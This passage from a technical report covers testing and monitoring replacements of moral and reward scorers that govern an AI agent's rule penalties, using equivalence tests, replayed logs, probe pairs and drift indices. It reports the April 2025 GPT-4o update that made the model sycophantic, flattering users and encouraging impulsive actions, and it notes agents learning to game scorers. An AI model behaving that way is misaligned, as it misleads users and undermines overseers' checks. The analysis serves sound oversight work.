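A judge can also become less accurate without being changed, because the systems it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used three base models and three training methods to train judges to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one when the same model wrote both. In the main experiment, the older answers came from models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and the newer answers came from models that solved 42% to 50%.

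Every judge trained on the older answers was less accurate on the newer ones. Retraining on newer answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the retrained judges lost little or no accuracy on the older answers. Results on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, including law and philosophy, were broadly similar. The judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training data, even when the answers came from the same models.

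These results give developers a reason to retrain a scorer whenever they upgrade the agent it scores. But changing both at once makes it harder to tell which one caused a change in behaviour.

Singh and colleagues tested only whether the retrained judges picked the correct answer in both presentation orders, though they call them drop-in replacements for the old judges. A retrained judge that picked the same options more decisively would do equally well on this test but could let an agent break a rule on a weaker preference.

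### Retraining with only the random seed changed

Scorers can diverge even when they are trained the same way. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. The models in each group of 25 had the same design and task data and differed only in their random seeds. The team combined five seeds for *pretraining*, the initial training on general text, with five for the later training on the task. The pretraining seed also determined which sample of text a model saw.

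On test data similar to the training data, the models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant replies. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often.

Many of the 16 candidates may have been about equally good, so this figure does not show how much the disagreements mattered. But each model gave its own winners higher scores than the other models did, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Disagreement grew further when the researchers trained a language model on one reward model's scores, because its answers moved away from the examples all the reward models had learned from. A team could therefore retrain a moral scorer on identical data and get the same test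 accuracy, but a different pattern of choices from the agent.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to deal with the offset that preference training leaves undetermined. They wanted to combine several models by taking the median or lowest score, which is meaningless if each model has a different offset for the same prompt. For preference data, they added this penalty to the training loss:

η·[m(chosen) + m(rejected)]²

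where η is a small positive number. It pulls the average of the two scores towards zero for each pair. Like Hong and colleagues' regulariser, which does this for a whole batch, it does not control the gap. Two scorers trained this way could have similar offsets and still put very different prices on a violation.

Averaging reward models reduced the effect of their individual errors, but not of errors they all shared. For summaries, the answer picked by a single one of the largest reward models beat the baseline 85.3% of the time. This rose to 90% when the researchers averaged five of them with different pretraining seeds. But when the researchers trained an assistant on the average, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Agreement between an old moral scorer and its replacement is therefore weak evidence that either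 is right about unusual cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a deployed product involved adding a reward signal, not replacing a scorer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

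OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights affect the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the new signal's contribution.

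A made-up example shows how this could happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below a candid one. If user ratings favour the flattering answer by 1 point, the candid answer still wins by 1 point, but if they favour it by 2.5 points, the flattering answer wins by 0.5. A rule penalty in a blended objective could be outweighed in the same way if a designer added a new reward that favoured violations. OpenAI's account gives no weights or score ranges, so we can't tell how closely this example matches the actual case.

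The usual checks did not stop the release. The update did well in tests on fixed datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the positive results. Its user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The new reward signal used the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in these trials.

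By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Removing the new reward signal would not have been enough, because the model had already learned from it.

### Applying the results to moral scorers

The exchange rate is calculated the same way whatever a scorer measures, but the sizes of the shifts in these studies may not apply to moral scorers. One reason is that the proposals were unrelated, whereas an agent compares options within one situation, so a shift shared by all the options cancels out.

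A change in how the scorer weighs moral criteria could have the opposite effect, because rule-breaking and rule-keeping options often differ on exactly those criteria. Suppose that in the confidentiality case disclosure scores 4 points higher for preventing harm and 2 points lower for preserving trust. If both criteria have a weight of 1, disclosure leads by 2 points, which is less than the penalty of 3. If a new scorer gives harm prevention a weight of 1.3 and trust a weight of 0.7, the lead becomes

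1.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = 3.8

and the assistant discloses the confidence. The average score over a varied anchor set might hardly move. The effect would also differ from rule to rule, whereas a change of spread multiplies every threshold by the same factor. A rule that often conflicts with preventing harm would become weaker, while one that protects people from harm might become stronger.

The studies could also check many scores against human reviewers' ratings or known correct answers. Gemma's new judge changed the gaps greatly, but it also agreed better with reviewers, which supports accepting the change. People disagree much more about moral cases, so a team may be unable to tell whether a new moral scorer is better or only reflects different priorities.

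Giving the new scorer the same written principles as the old one may not preserve the trade-off either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) told judges to love a particular animal, or trained them to prefer it, and had them score lists of invented syllables or numbers written by small language models. In 17 of 48 set-ups, models trained on those scores moved reliably towards the judge's favourite animal, although their lists never mentioned it. Judges with the same preference but from another model family favoured different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no such transfer from them. The experiment did not test moral principles, but it shows that two judges with the same stated preference can reward different outputs.

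The direction of the change is hard to predict too. In Sauter and Schirmer's moral dilemmas, newer models from most providers were more inclined to follow rules, while some newer judges of research proposals were stricter and others more lenient. Mistral's new version failed on proposals but still worked on code, so good results on one kind of material do not guarantee them on another. A team replacing a moral scorer would have to measure the effect on its own cases, with its own rules and penalties.

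## Testing a new scorer before release

Teams usually accept a new scorer if it picks the better answer at least as often as the old one. That check cannot detect a change in how much moral score offsets a rule penalty. To detect one, a team has to run the complete decision rule, including penalties, with both scorers on the same cases and compare the choices. Most of the methods for this come from research on updating other kinds of models.

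### What accuracy and reward distances leave out

*RewardBench* (2024), a widely used public test of reward models, counts how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because it offers one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it. But both tests depend only on the order of the scores, so a scorer and a copy that multiplies all its scores by 1.8 get the same result.

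One part of RewardBench 2 compares the gaps between scores. It has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. Multiplying all scores by 1.8 also multiplies both gaps by 1.8, so the copy again gets the same result. A test can only detect the change if it compares a gap with something outside the scorer, such as a penalty of 3 points.

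Relying on benchmark results could make the problem worse. Malik and colleagues found that training a reward model on its data more than once, which developers usually avoid, sometimes improved its results. Longer training also tends to widen the gaps between scores, so the scorer with the best benchmark result may also be one whose scores more easily outweigh the fixed penalties for breaking rules.

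A more mathematical approach is to measure the distance between two reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC for this purpose. It first removes *potential shaping*, a kind of bonus that never changes which behaviour is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations and converts it into a distance:

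D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its correlation with other rewards, so the distance between the original scorer and its 1.8-times copy is 0. *STARC* (2023) gives an equivalent formula that divides each reward by its size before comparing the two, which removes the scale explicitly.

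Gleave and colleagues wanted their distance measure to treat rewards as equivalent if they always lead to the same best behaviour. They prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other. The guarantee does not cover a blended objective, where the moral score is only one part of the total.

A team could apply the same formula to the totals instead. Suppose the moral scores have a standard deviation of 2, one action in eight breaks a rule with a penalty of 3, and violations are uncorrelated with moral scores. The totals before and after the stretch then have a correlation of 0.982, which gives a distance of 0.096. The distance is above zero, but it does not show whether the agent will break the rule more or less often.

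### Research on backward compatibility

Software engineers call an update *backward compatible* if programs that relied on the old version still work with the new one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, applied the idea to models that advise people. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

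Researchers trained one set of classifiers on 200 examples and another on 5,000. More data made the classifiers better at telling the two outcomes apart, but compatibility, the share of the old classifier's correct predictions that the new one also got right, was often poor. For a simple classifier predicting deaths in hospital, compatibility was 0.40, so the better model failed on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right.

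Bansal and colleagues also had paid volunteers play a game in which they could accept an AI system's advice or work out the answer themselves at a cost. Halfway through, the system's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. If the update introduced errors on cases the old system got right, the players did worse than they would have done with the old system, because they had to relearn when to trust the advice. A rule penalty has a similar problem after a scorer swap, because a designer chose it to suit the old scorer and nothing adjusts it to the new one.

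Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied the same problem in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They call a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*, and the reverse a *positive flip*. Two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values were both 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images exactly one of them was right.

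Their remedy, *focal distillation*, adds a term to the training loss that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's, with extra weight on cases the old model got right. In one experiment, this reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The best-performing version penalises the squared difference between the two models' raw outputs. For a moral scorer, a term like this would help preserve the old scale as well as the old order, though nobody appears to have tried it for that purpose.

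Later work has extended this approach. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) focuses on cases that a classifier gets right so narrowly that a slight shift is enough to cause an error. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that require the negative flip rate to be zero or below a set limit. *RAGFlip* (2026) is the closest to a scorer swap, because it replaces one component of a larger system without retraining it. The component is a retriever, which finds documents for a language model, and the paper counts negative flips query by query.

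The evidence on language models used as judges is similar. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared how successive versions of several models graded the relevance of texts to search queries, using the same instructions each time. On one of two datasets, exact agreement with human grades rose from 46.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 54.1% with version 3.5. Yet across both datasets, the newer version got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that the older one had got right.

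All these studies count errors against known correct answers, which a team testing a moral scorer often lacks. The team can still observe whether a decision changed and in which direction, so it is useful to separate flips towards violation, where the agent followed the rule before the swap and breaks it afterwards, from flips away from violation.

### Freezing everything except the scorer

Before the comparison, the team fixes the weights, penalties, thresholds, candidate actions and the model that detects violations. If the scorer is a language model, the team also fixes its instructions and the code that reads a score from its reply. Such code can greatly affect the measured results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracted a model's final answers to a set of mathematics problems. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although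 the model's output was identical.

Yu and colleagues took similar care with a method that uses exam questions to grade texts. The earliest model in each family wrote the questions, and all later versions used the same ones. If each version had written its own, a change in the grades could have come from the questions.

The team should also save the candidate actions and give both scorers the same set. If the agent proposes new ones in each run, the team cannot tell whether a different choice comes from the scorer or from the proposals. For a system that picks the best of 16 candidates, the team has to save all 16, because the new scorer may pick one that the old scorer ranked low. The test should, however, update reference scores and running averages exactly as the working system would, so that it also detects errors such as comparing new scores with a reference score saved from the old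 scorer.

These steps suit a system that uses the total to choose between actions. If the total is a training reward, they show which answers the new scorer would reward, but not what the agent would learn. In that case, the team also has to train two copies of the agent from the same starting point, one with the old scorer and one with the new, and test both.

### Probe pairs with rising stakes

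A *probe pair* is a test case with one option that breaks a rule and one that keeps it. A panel rates the moral stakes of each pair from 0 to 10 without seeing any scores. For each rule, the team writes a series of pairs in which the stakes rise in steps and little else changes. For the confidentiality rule, the harm that disclosure would prevent could range from a moment's embarrassment to a death. Each step needs many different scenarios, because a scorer may react to details of a particular story.

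The team then runs the full decision procedure on every pair with each scorer and records how often the agent breaks the rule at each step. The point where it breaks the rule in 50% of the pairs is that scorer's effective exchange rate, in units of human-judged stakes.

The figures below are invented. The gap between the old scorer's scores for disclosing and keeping the confidence averages half the stakes rating, and it varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The new scorer's gap is 1.8 times as large in every scenario, and the penalty is 3.

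| Stakes as judged by people | Disclosures with the old scorer | Disclosures with the new scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 4 | 9% | 67% |
| 6 | 50% | 96% |
| 8 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

The halfway point falls from 6.0 to 3.3, so the assistant now discloses confidences when the stakes are just over half as high as before, even though an accuracy test would have shown no difference between the old and new scorers.

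Unlike comparing scores, running the decision rule also detects changes that come from an unscored default, a cut-off, a sigmoid or a normalisation step, even if the team has not worked out how each of these responds to a new scorer.

Comparing several rules helps to identify the cause. If the score gap grows in proportion to the stakes, stretching all scores uniformly lowers every rule's half-way point by the same proportion. If the half-way point falls by 40% for the confidentiality rule but rises for the deception rule, the new scorer probably weighs moral considerations differently.

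### Replaying logged decisions

Probe pairs measure how large a difference in moral score it takes to outweigh a rule penalty, but they don't show how often the new scorer will change the agent's decisions. To estimate that, the team replays decisions from the system's logs with both the old and new scorers. This requires logs that contain every candidate action, not only the one the agent chose.

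Flips towards violation and flips away from it need separate counts, because they cancel out in a total. Suppose that in 1,000 logged decisions the agent broke a rule 60 times with the old scorer and 62 times with the new one. The difference of two could come from 21 flips towards violation and 19 away from it, in which case 40 users would have received a different decision.

Gains and losses often cancel on this scale when developers compare similar models. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between language models and compressed versions that use less memory. The share of items that only one version got right was typically about five times the difference in overall accuracy. In 145 comparisons, the two versions had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right.

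Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found the same pattern in model updates. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of them and reliably worse on 10.3%.

The direction of the flips also helps identify their cause. Between two scored options, stretching the scores uniformly flips choices only towards violation, and compressing them uniformly flips choices only away from it. If the team finds many flips in both directions, the scorer has become noisier, changed its calibration or reordered some options, and no single multiplier will describe the change.

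Replaying only the cases most likely to flip would save work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence, or measures of how far its outputs had moved, could predict negative flips. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while measures that compared the two versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No measure was best for every task and every pair of versions, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

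With a blended objective, the old totals are a more direct indicator because they show how close each decision was to break-even. A small uniform stretch of the scores flips only the decisions just below break-even. But a new scorer that rates cases differently in other ways can flip decisions that were not close, so the team should also replay a random sample of those further from break-even.

### Separating the swap from ordinary noise

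Some decisions would flip even if the scorer stayed the same, as with the judges of research proposals, so the team should run the old version twice and count the flips between the two runs.

A short calculation shows how to use these counts. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in a given case with probability p under the old scorer and q under the new one, and that the runs are independent. Two old runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two new runs with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each differs with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves

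(p − q)²

Suppose the probability of a violation rises from 0.2 under the old version to 0.6 under the new one. The two versions then differ 56% of the time, while repeat runs differ 32% of the time for the old version and 48% for the new. The excess is 56% minus the average of the two repeat rates, or 16 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.4 change in probability. If the probability is 0.5 under both versions, they differ half the time, but so do repeat runs of each, so the excess is 0. The test needs two runs of each version, because subtracting only the old version's repeat rate would have given an excess of 24 points in the first example.

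The difference between the two kinds of flip needs no such correction. Its expected value is q − p, so noise makes it less precise but does not bias it.

Comparing single runs is an unreliable way to find which cases have changed. Cacioli asked both versions of Llama each question ten times and counted a change as reliable only if it was larger than the variation between repeated answers could explain. A single run of each version had missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it had flagged (25%) were not reliable. Part of the mismatch may arise because the single runs used the model's most likely answer, while the repeated runs sampled answers at random. Cacioli estimates that three repetitions per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90.

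A scorer's overall agreement with human grades can stay the same between runs even when individual decisions change, because opposite changes can cancel out. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times with randomness switched off, and its agreement with human grades varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. That was enough for their comparison of overall agreement, but a team testing a moral scorer would also have to count the decisions that changed between runs.

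A reward model normally gives the same input the same score each time, so repeat runs produce no flips. To measure the noise that comes from training, the team can retrain the old scorer with a new random seed and count the flips. If the new scorer causes about as many, its new data or design may have had little effect beyond that of retraining. The flips could still harm the people affected.

### Testing for equivalence

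The burden of proof should be on showing that a new version is equivalent to the old one, but teams often release it if a test finds no significant difference. As Singh puts it, failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence. With 20 cases, almost no change would be significant.

An *equivalence test* assumes that the two versions differ by at least a stated margin, and we test whether the data contradict that assumption. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against a difference beyond the upper margin and one against a difference beyond the lower. At the 5% level, a new version passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

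The team has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it could always find one wide enough to call the scorers equivalent. Zhang and Yang calculated some of their margins from the data, so they do not present the results based on those margins as proof of equivalence. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was practically as good as the original and found that none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

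The choice of margin also needs to be justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to test whether eight models performed alike, because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points away. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the result depends on the margin.

A team could base the margin for a moral scorer on how many extra violations it is prepared to accept. Suppose it lets the penalty's value in old points change by up to 10%. If the new scorer stretches the gaps by a factor of 1.1, a penalty of 3 is worth 2.73 old points. When the gaps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, violations rise from 6.7% to 8.6% of cases. When the standard deviation is 1, they more than double, from 0.13% to 0.32%. A margin that is reasonable for a minor rule may therefore be too wide for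 a rule the agent should almost never break.

A statistically significant difference is not necessarily a reason to fail the scorer. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points for the difference in difficulty between the two languages. Standard tests found a significant difference for four of the twelve models, but the difference never exceeded 4.8 points, and all twelve passed the equivalence test.

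#### Violation rates

Singh gives a formula for the number of cases such a test needs when both versions face the same ones. If the versions disagree on a share d of the cases and the margin is M, the number is

n = (z₁ + z₂)²·d/M²

where z₁ is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ depends on how likely the test should be to pass two versions with no overall difference. Singh uses 0.84 and describes this as an 80% chance. But a version can fail on either side of the margin, so 0.84 gives a chance of only 60%. For 80%, z₂ has to be 1.28, which requires about 39% more cases.

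If the scorers lead to different decisions in 8% of cases and the margin on the violation rate is 2 percentage points, the corrected formula gives 1,713 cases. A margin of 1 point would need 6,852, four times as many. The number depends on how often the decisions differ, regardless of how hard the cases are.

Passing this test shows only that the overall violation rate is about the same. Flips in opposite directions also cancel out in this rate, so the team needs a separate limit on the total number of flips.

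#### Flip rates

If the team finds no flips at all in n independent cases, the highest flip rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the value of f for which

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, f is 0.99%. A convenient approximation is 3/n.

| Independent cases without a flip | Highest plausible flip rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One flip in 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Even at 1%, a system that makes a million decisions a day could have up to 10,000 flips a day.

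The cases have to be independent. If a team writes 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, it has 300 cases, but a scorer that treats one version correctly will probably treat the others correctly too. In the worst case, the test provides no more evidence than 30 independent cases would, and the limit is 9.5%.

#### The ratio of spreads

The team can also estimate the stretch α directly. For each probe pair, it calculates the gap between the two options' moral scores, once with the old scorer and once with the new one. Gaps work better than raw scores because subtraction cancels any offset the two options share. The team then estimates α by dividing the standard deviation of the new gaps by that of the old gaps.

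If the two sets of gaps follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of approximately

√[(1 − ρ²)/(n − 1)]

Scoring the same cases with both versions is what makes the estimate precise. A sample that happens to contain extreme cases increases both standard deviations, and much of the effect cancels in the ratio. With 200 shared cases and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is

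√[(1 − 0.81)/199] = 0.031

With two separate samples of 200, ρ would be 0 and the standard error 0.071.

A 10% margin allows ratios between 1/1.1 and 1.1, or logarithms between −0.095 and 0.095. The 90% interval extends 0.051 on either side of the estimated logarithm, so it fits within the margin, and the new scorer passes, if the estimated ratio is between about 0.96 and 1.05. If the true ratio is 1, this happens 85% of the time. A 5% margin would allow logarithms only between −0.049 and 0.049. The interval is wider than that, so no result from 200 cases could pass.

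The formula assumes that the gaps are normally distributed, so it understates the uncertainty in a standard deviation when a few gaps are very large. It also fits badly when a judge gives nearly every option the same score, as the new Mistral judge did with research proposals. In such cases the team can use a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the test cases and recalculates the ratio each time.

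The team also has to remove noise from the estimate. In the earlier example, a new scorer's random errors raised the standard deviation from 2 to 2.5, so the ratio alone would give a stretch of 1.25. If repeat runs show that the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the team can subtract their variance. This leaves a standard deviation of √(6.25 − 2.25) = 2, so the stretch is 1.

### How the test can go wrong

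The most common weakness in a test set is probably a lack of cases near break-even. Suppose the gaps in a team's test set have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.5. With a penalty of 3, the agent almost never breaks the rule. If the new scorer stretches the gaps by a factor of 1.8, the agent breaks the rule in about 0.04% of cases, and the team has an 88% chance of seeing no flips in 300 cases. The result would look reassuring even though the penalty's weight relative to the moral scores had fallen by 44%.

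Probe pairs can have the same weakness. In the table of disclosures, moving the old half-way point from 6 to 5 would raise disclosures from 50% to 75% at stakes of 6, but only from 0.4% to 2.3% at stakes of 2. The steps should therefore be closest together around the old half-way point and extend far enough on both sides to include the new one.

A test can also have too few cases per rule. If a team divides 300 cases equally among ten rules and finds no flips, it can say that the overall flip rate is probably below 1%, but only that the rate for each rule is probably below 9.5%. Probe pairs also need enough scenarios. In the example, the standard error of the half-way point is about 0.3 units, or 5% of its value, with 40 scenarios at the step nearest that point, and 0.6 units with ten.

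Requiring all ten rules to pass their equivalence tests makes a good scorer much more likely to fail, but it does not increase the risk of approving a scorer that has changed how much one rule's penalty counts against the moral score. If an unchanged scorer passes each test 85% of the time and the results are independent, it passes all ten only 20% of the time. The remedy is to collect more cases per rule, not to widen the margins after a failure.

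The test is meaningless if the stakes labels come from the scorer under test. If each version rates the stakes in its own points, both will break the rule at a gap of exactly 3 points, because that is the nominal exchange rate, and the test will pass at any value of α. Labels from a related language model are less circular, but that model may have the same blind spots. Researchers often use models to label data. Malik and colleagues had two language models label answers as accurate or inaccurate and kept only those on which both agreed, with spot checks by people. Relying on agreement between models is easier to justify for facts than for moral stakes, where two models may agree because they learned from similar data.

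Opposite shifts in two domains can cancel out in an average. Suppose revealing a confidence counts as 3 points against an action under the old scorer, but under the new one it counts as 2 in medical cases and 4.5 in workplace cases. The ratios of new to old are 2/3 and 3/2, so their logarithms average 0. A test on the combined cases could find no change, even though the assistant had become more willing to discuss patients and less willing to report misconduct at work.

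Real updates can improve a model in some domains and make it worse in others. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. A team could not have used one family's results to predict which domain would get worse in the other, so it has to set the margin for each important domain separately, with enough cases in each.

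The effect of replacing a scorer depends on the instructions as much as on the subject. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human grades on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with direct grading instructions but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the exam questions. Results from one set of instructions are therefore a poor guide to how a scorer will perform with another.

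Finally, a test set becomes less reliable with use. If a team adjusts the new scorer until it passes, the scorer may work only on those probe pairs. The same can happen by accident if the pairs are public and end up in the scorer's training data. Malik and colleagues used mostly unpublished human prompts for a similar reason. A team can keep some probe pairs back for the final decision, but even these cover actions the agent proposed before the swap. If the agent then trains with the new scorer, it may learn to propose actions that were not in any test case.

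## Monitoring scores and decisions in service

Tests before release cover only the cases a team has collected and the changes it knows about. Once the system is in service, users bring new problems, the agent's behavior may change, and a company that hosts the scorer may update it without notice. The team can detect such changes from its logs if the logs include the quantities that determine whether the agent breaks a rule.

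### What to log

For each decision, the system should record the scorer's version and the weights, penalties and thresholds in force. It should also record every candidate action with its moral score, the violations the detector reported, and the agent's choice. If the scorer is a language model, the record should include its instructions and settings.

The team can then calculate the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of the scores for each day or week. Quantiles, such as the score that 95% of actions fall below, show changes at the extremes that an average can hide. The team can also track the share of actions that receive the most common score, which would reveal a collapse like that of the newer Mistral judge on research proposals.

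None of these figures takes the penalty into account. A more direct measure is the gap between the best rule-breaking and the best rule-keeping option, divided by the penalty:

r = w·[m(b) − m(c)]/λ

Here b is the rule-breaking option with the highest total, and c is the rule-keeping option with the highest total. If b breaks several rules, λ is the sum of their penalties. The agent breaks a rule when r is above 1. In the confidentiality case, r is 0.67, and multiplying the scores by 1.8 raises it to 1.2.

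The next table shows how the same stretch would appear in the logs for two rules, each with a penalty of 3. The gaps have a mean of 0 for both rules, with a standard deviation of 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

| Logged figure | First rule, before and after | Second rule, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of r | 0.67, then 1.20 | 0.33, then 0.60 |
| Decisions with r between 0.9 and 1.1 | 3.9%, then 4.7% | 0.3%, then 3.3% |
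| Violations | 6.7%, then 20% | 0.13%, then 4.8% |

For the first rule, the share of decisions close to break-even hardly changes, because the stretch moves some decisions out of that range and others in. This share is more useful for estimating how many decisions the next swap could flip. If a new scorer multiplied every gap by α, it would flip the logged decisions with r between 1/α and 1. A stretch of 1.1 would flip about 2% of decisions under the first rule.

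Each rule needs its own violation count, because a rise in rare but serious violations can be hidden in the total. Even separate counts are slow to show a change in the scores. If the scores stretch by 10%, a team that logs 1,000 decisions under the second rule would see about three violations instead of one, which could easily be chance, but the standard deviation of r would rise by about four times its standard error. The counts also depend on the violation detector, so people should check a sample of decisions in which it reported no violation.

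### The population stability index

Banks use the *population stability index* to check whether the people applying for loans still resemble those on whom the bank built its credit model. A team can use it to compare this month's scores with those of a reference month. It sorts the scores into bins and calculates

Σ(p − q)·ln(p/q)

where p is the current share of scores in a bin and q is the reference share. The index is 0 when every share is the same as before.

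| Bin | Reference share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Low | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Middle | 40% | 20% | 0.139 |
| High | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Highest scores | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |

The contributions add up to 0.28, which is above the customary alarm level of 0.25.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and customary levels to Lewis (1994). In his example, a bank needed to take no action when the value was below 0.10, investigate when it was between 0.10 and 0.25, and possibly rebuild its model when it was above 0.25. Lewis did not derive these levels from a particular size of change, and they do not depend on the number of cases used to calculate the index.

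Potgieter and colleagues simulated the consequences. The table gives the chance that the index reaches 0.25 with ten equal-sized bins, first when nothing has changed and then after a moderate change (a true index value of 0.10).

| Cases | No change | Moderate change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | Almost 0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 0.03% |

The false alarms with 50 cases arise because chance alone makes the bins uneven. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of cases. With ten bins and 50 cases, that is 9/50, or 0.18. The missed changes with 500 cases are less serious than they seem, because the index then settles near its true value of 0.10, where Lewis's lower level would often prompt an investigation.

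Their alternative starts from a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points for any bin. The test assumes that every bin is within the tolerance and raises an alarm only when the data contradict this, whereas a pre-release equivalence test assumes the tolerance is exceeded until the data show otherwise. Assuming that the bins are within tolerance suits a daily check, which would otherwise raise constant alarms. The test uses the statistic Σ(p − q)²/q, with an alarm level that depends on the number of cases and bins. The tolerance cannot exceed the smallest reference share, so a team with very small bins must choose a strict tolerance.

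Neither version of the index measures the effective exchange rate, but the index can be related to it when scores are normally distributed and the bins are very narrow. If a new scorer stretches the scores around their mean by a factor of α, the index is ½(α − 1/α)². If it adds a constant equal to d standard deviations, the index is d².

| Index | Stretch that produces it | Penalty of 3, in old points | Offset that produces it |
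|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 2.40 | 0.32 standard deviations |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 0.50 standard deviations |

A scorer could therefore reduce the penalty's effective strength by 29% before the index reached 0.25. By then, violations of the first rule in the logging example would have risen from 6.7% to 14%. Wider bins make the index even less sensitive. Shifting every score by half a standard deviation would also set off the alarm, although it would not change a choice between two scored options. The index is more informative if the team calculates it from the ratio r, because such shifts cancel there.

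### What live scores can hide

Two sets of scores can have identical histograms even when individual cases have swapped scores. Suppose a month's log contains 100 emergencies, in which the scorer rates disclosing a confidence 4 points above keeping it, and 100 trivial disputes, in which the difference is 1 point. With a penalty of 3, the assistant discloses only in the emergencies. If a new scorer swaps the two differences, the assistant discloses only in the trivial disputes, but the distribution of r, the stability index and the number of violations all stay the same.

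The team can find this error only by comparing scores for the same cases. If the team can still run the old scorer, both versions can score a sample of live decisions while only one controls the agent. Otherwise, the team has to compare new scores with saved ones.

Live scores can also change while the scorer stays the same. A public emergency would bring more cases in which disclosure does a lot of good, and an agent trained on the moral scores will learn to propose actions that score well. A team that saw r rise during an emergency might blame the scorer and raise the penalty just when more violations were justified.

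The opposite mistake has occurred with Perspective API, a hosted service that scores how toxic a text is. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the API's toxicity scores for the same texts generally fell over the years as the service changed. Researchers who compared a new language model's scores with saved scores for an older one could therefore conclude that the new model was less toxic when only the scorer had changed. Scores for all the attributes the service returned had shifted, and toxicity was among the three that shifted least.

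An anchor set removes this ambiguity, because a new user or a new habit of the agent cannot affect its scores.

### Deciding whether the scorer or the system changed

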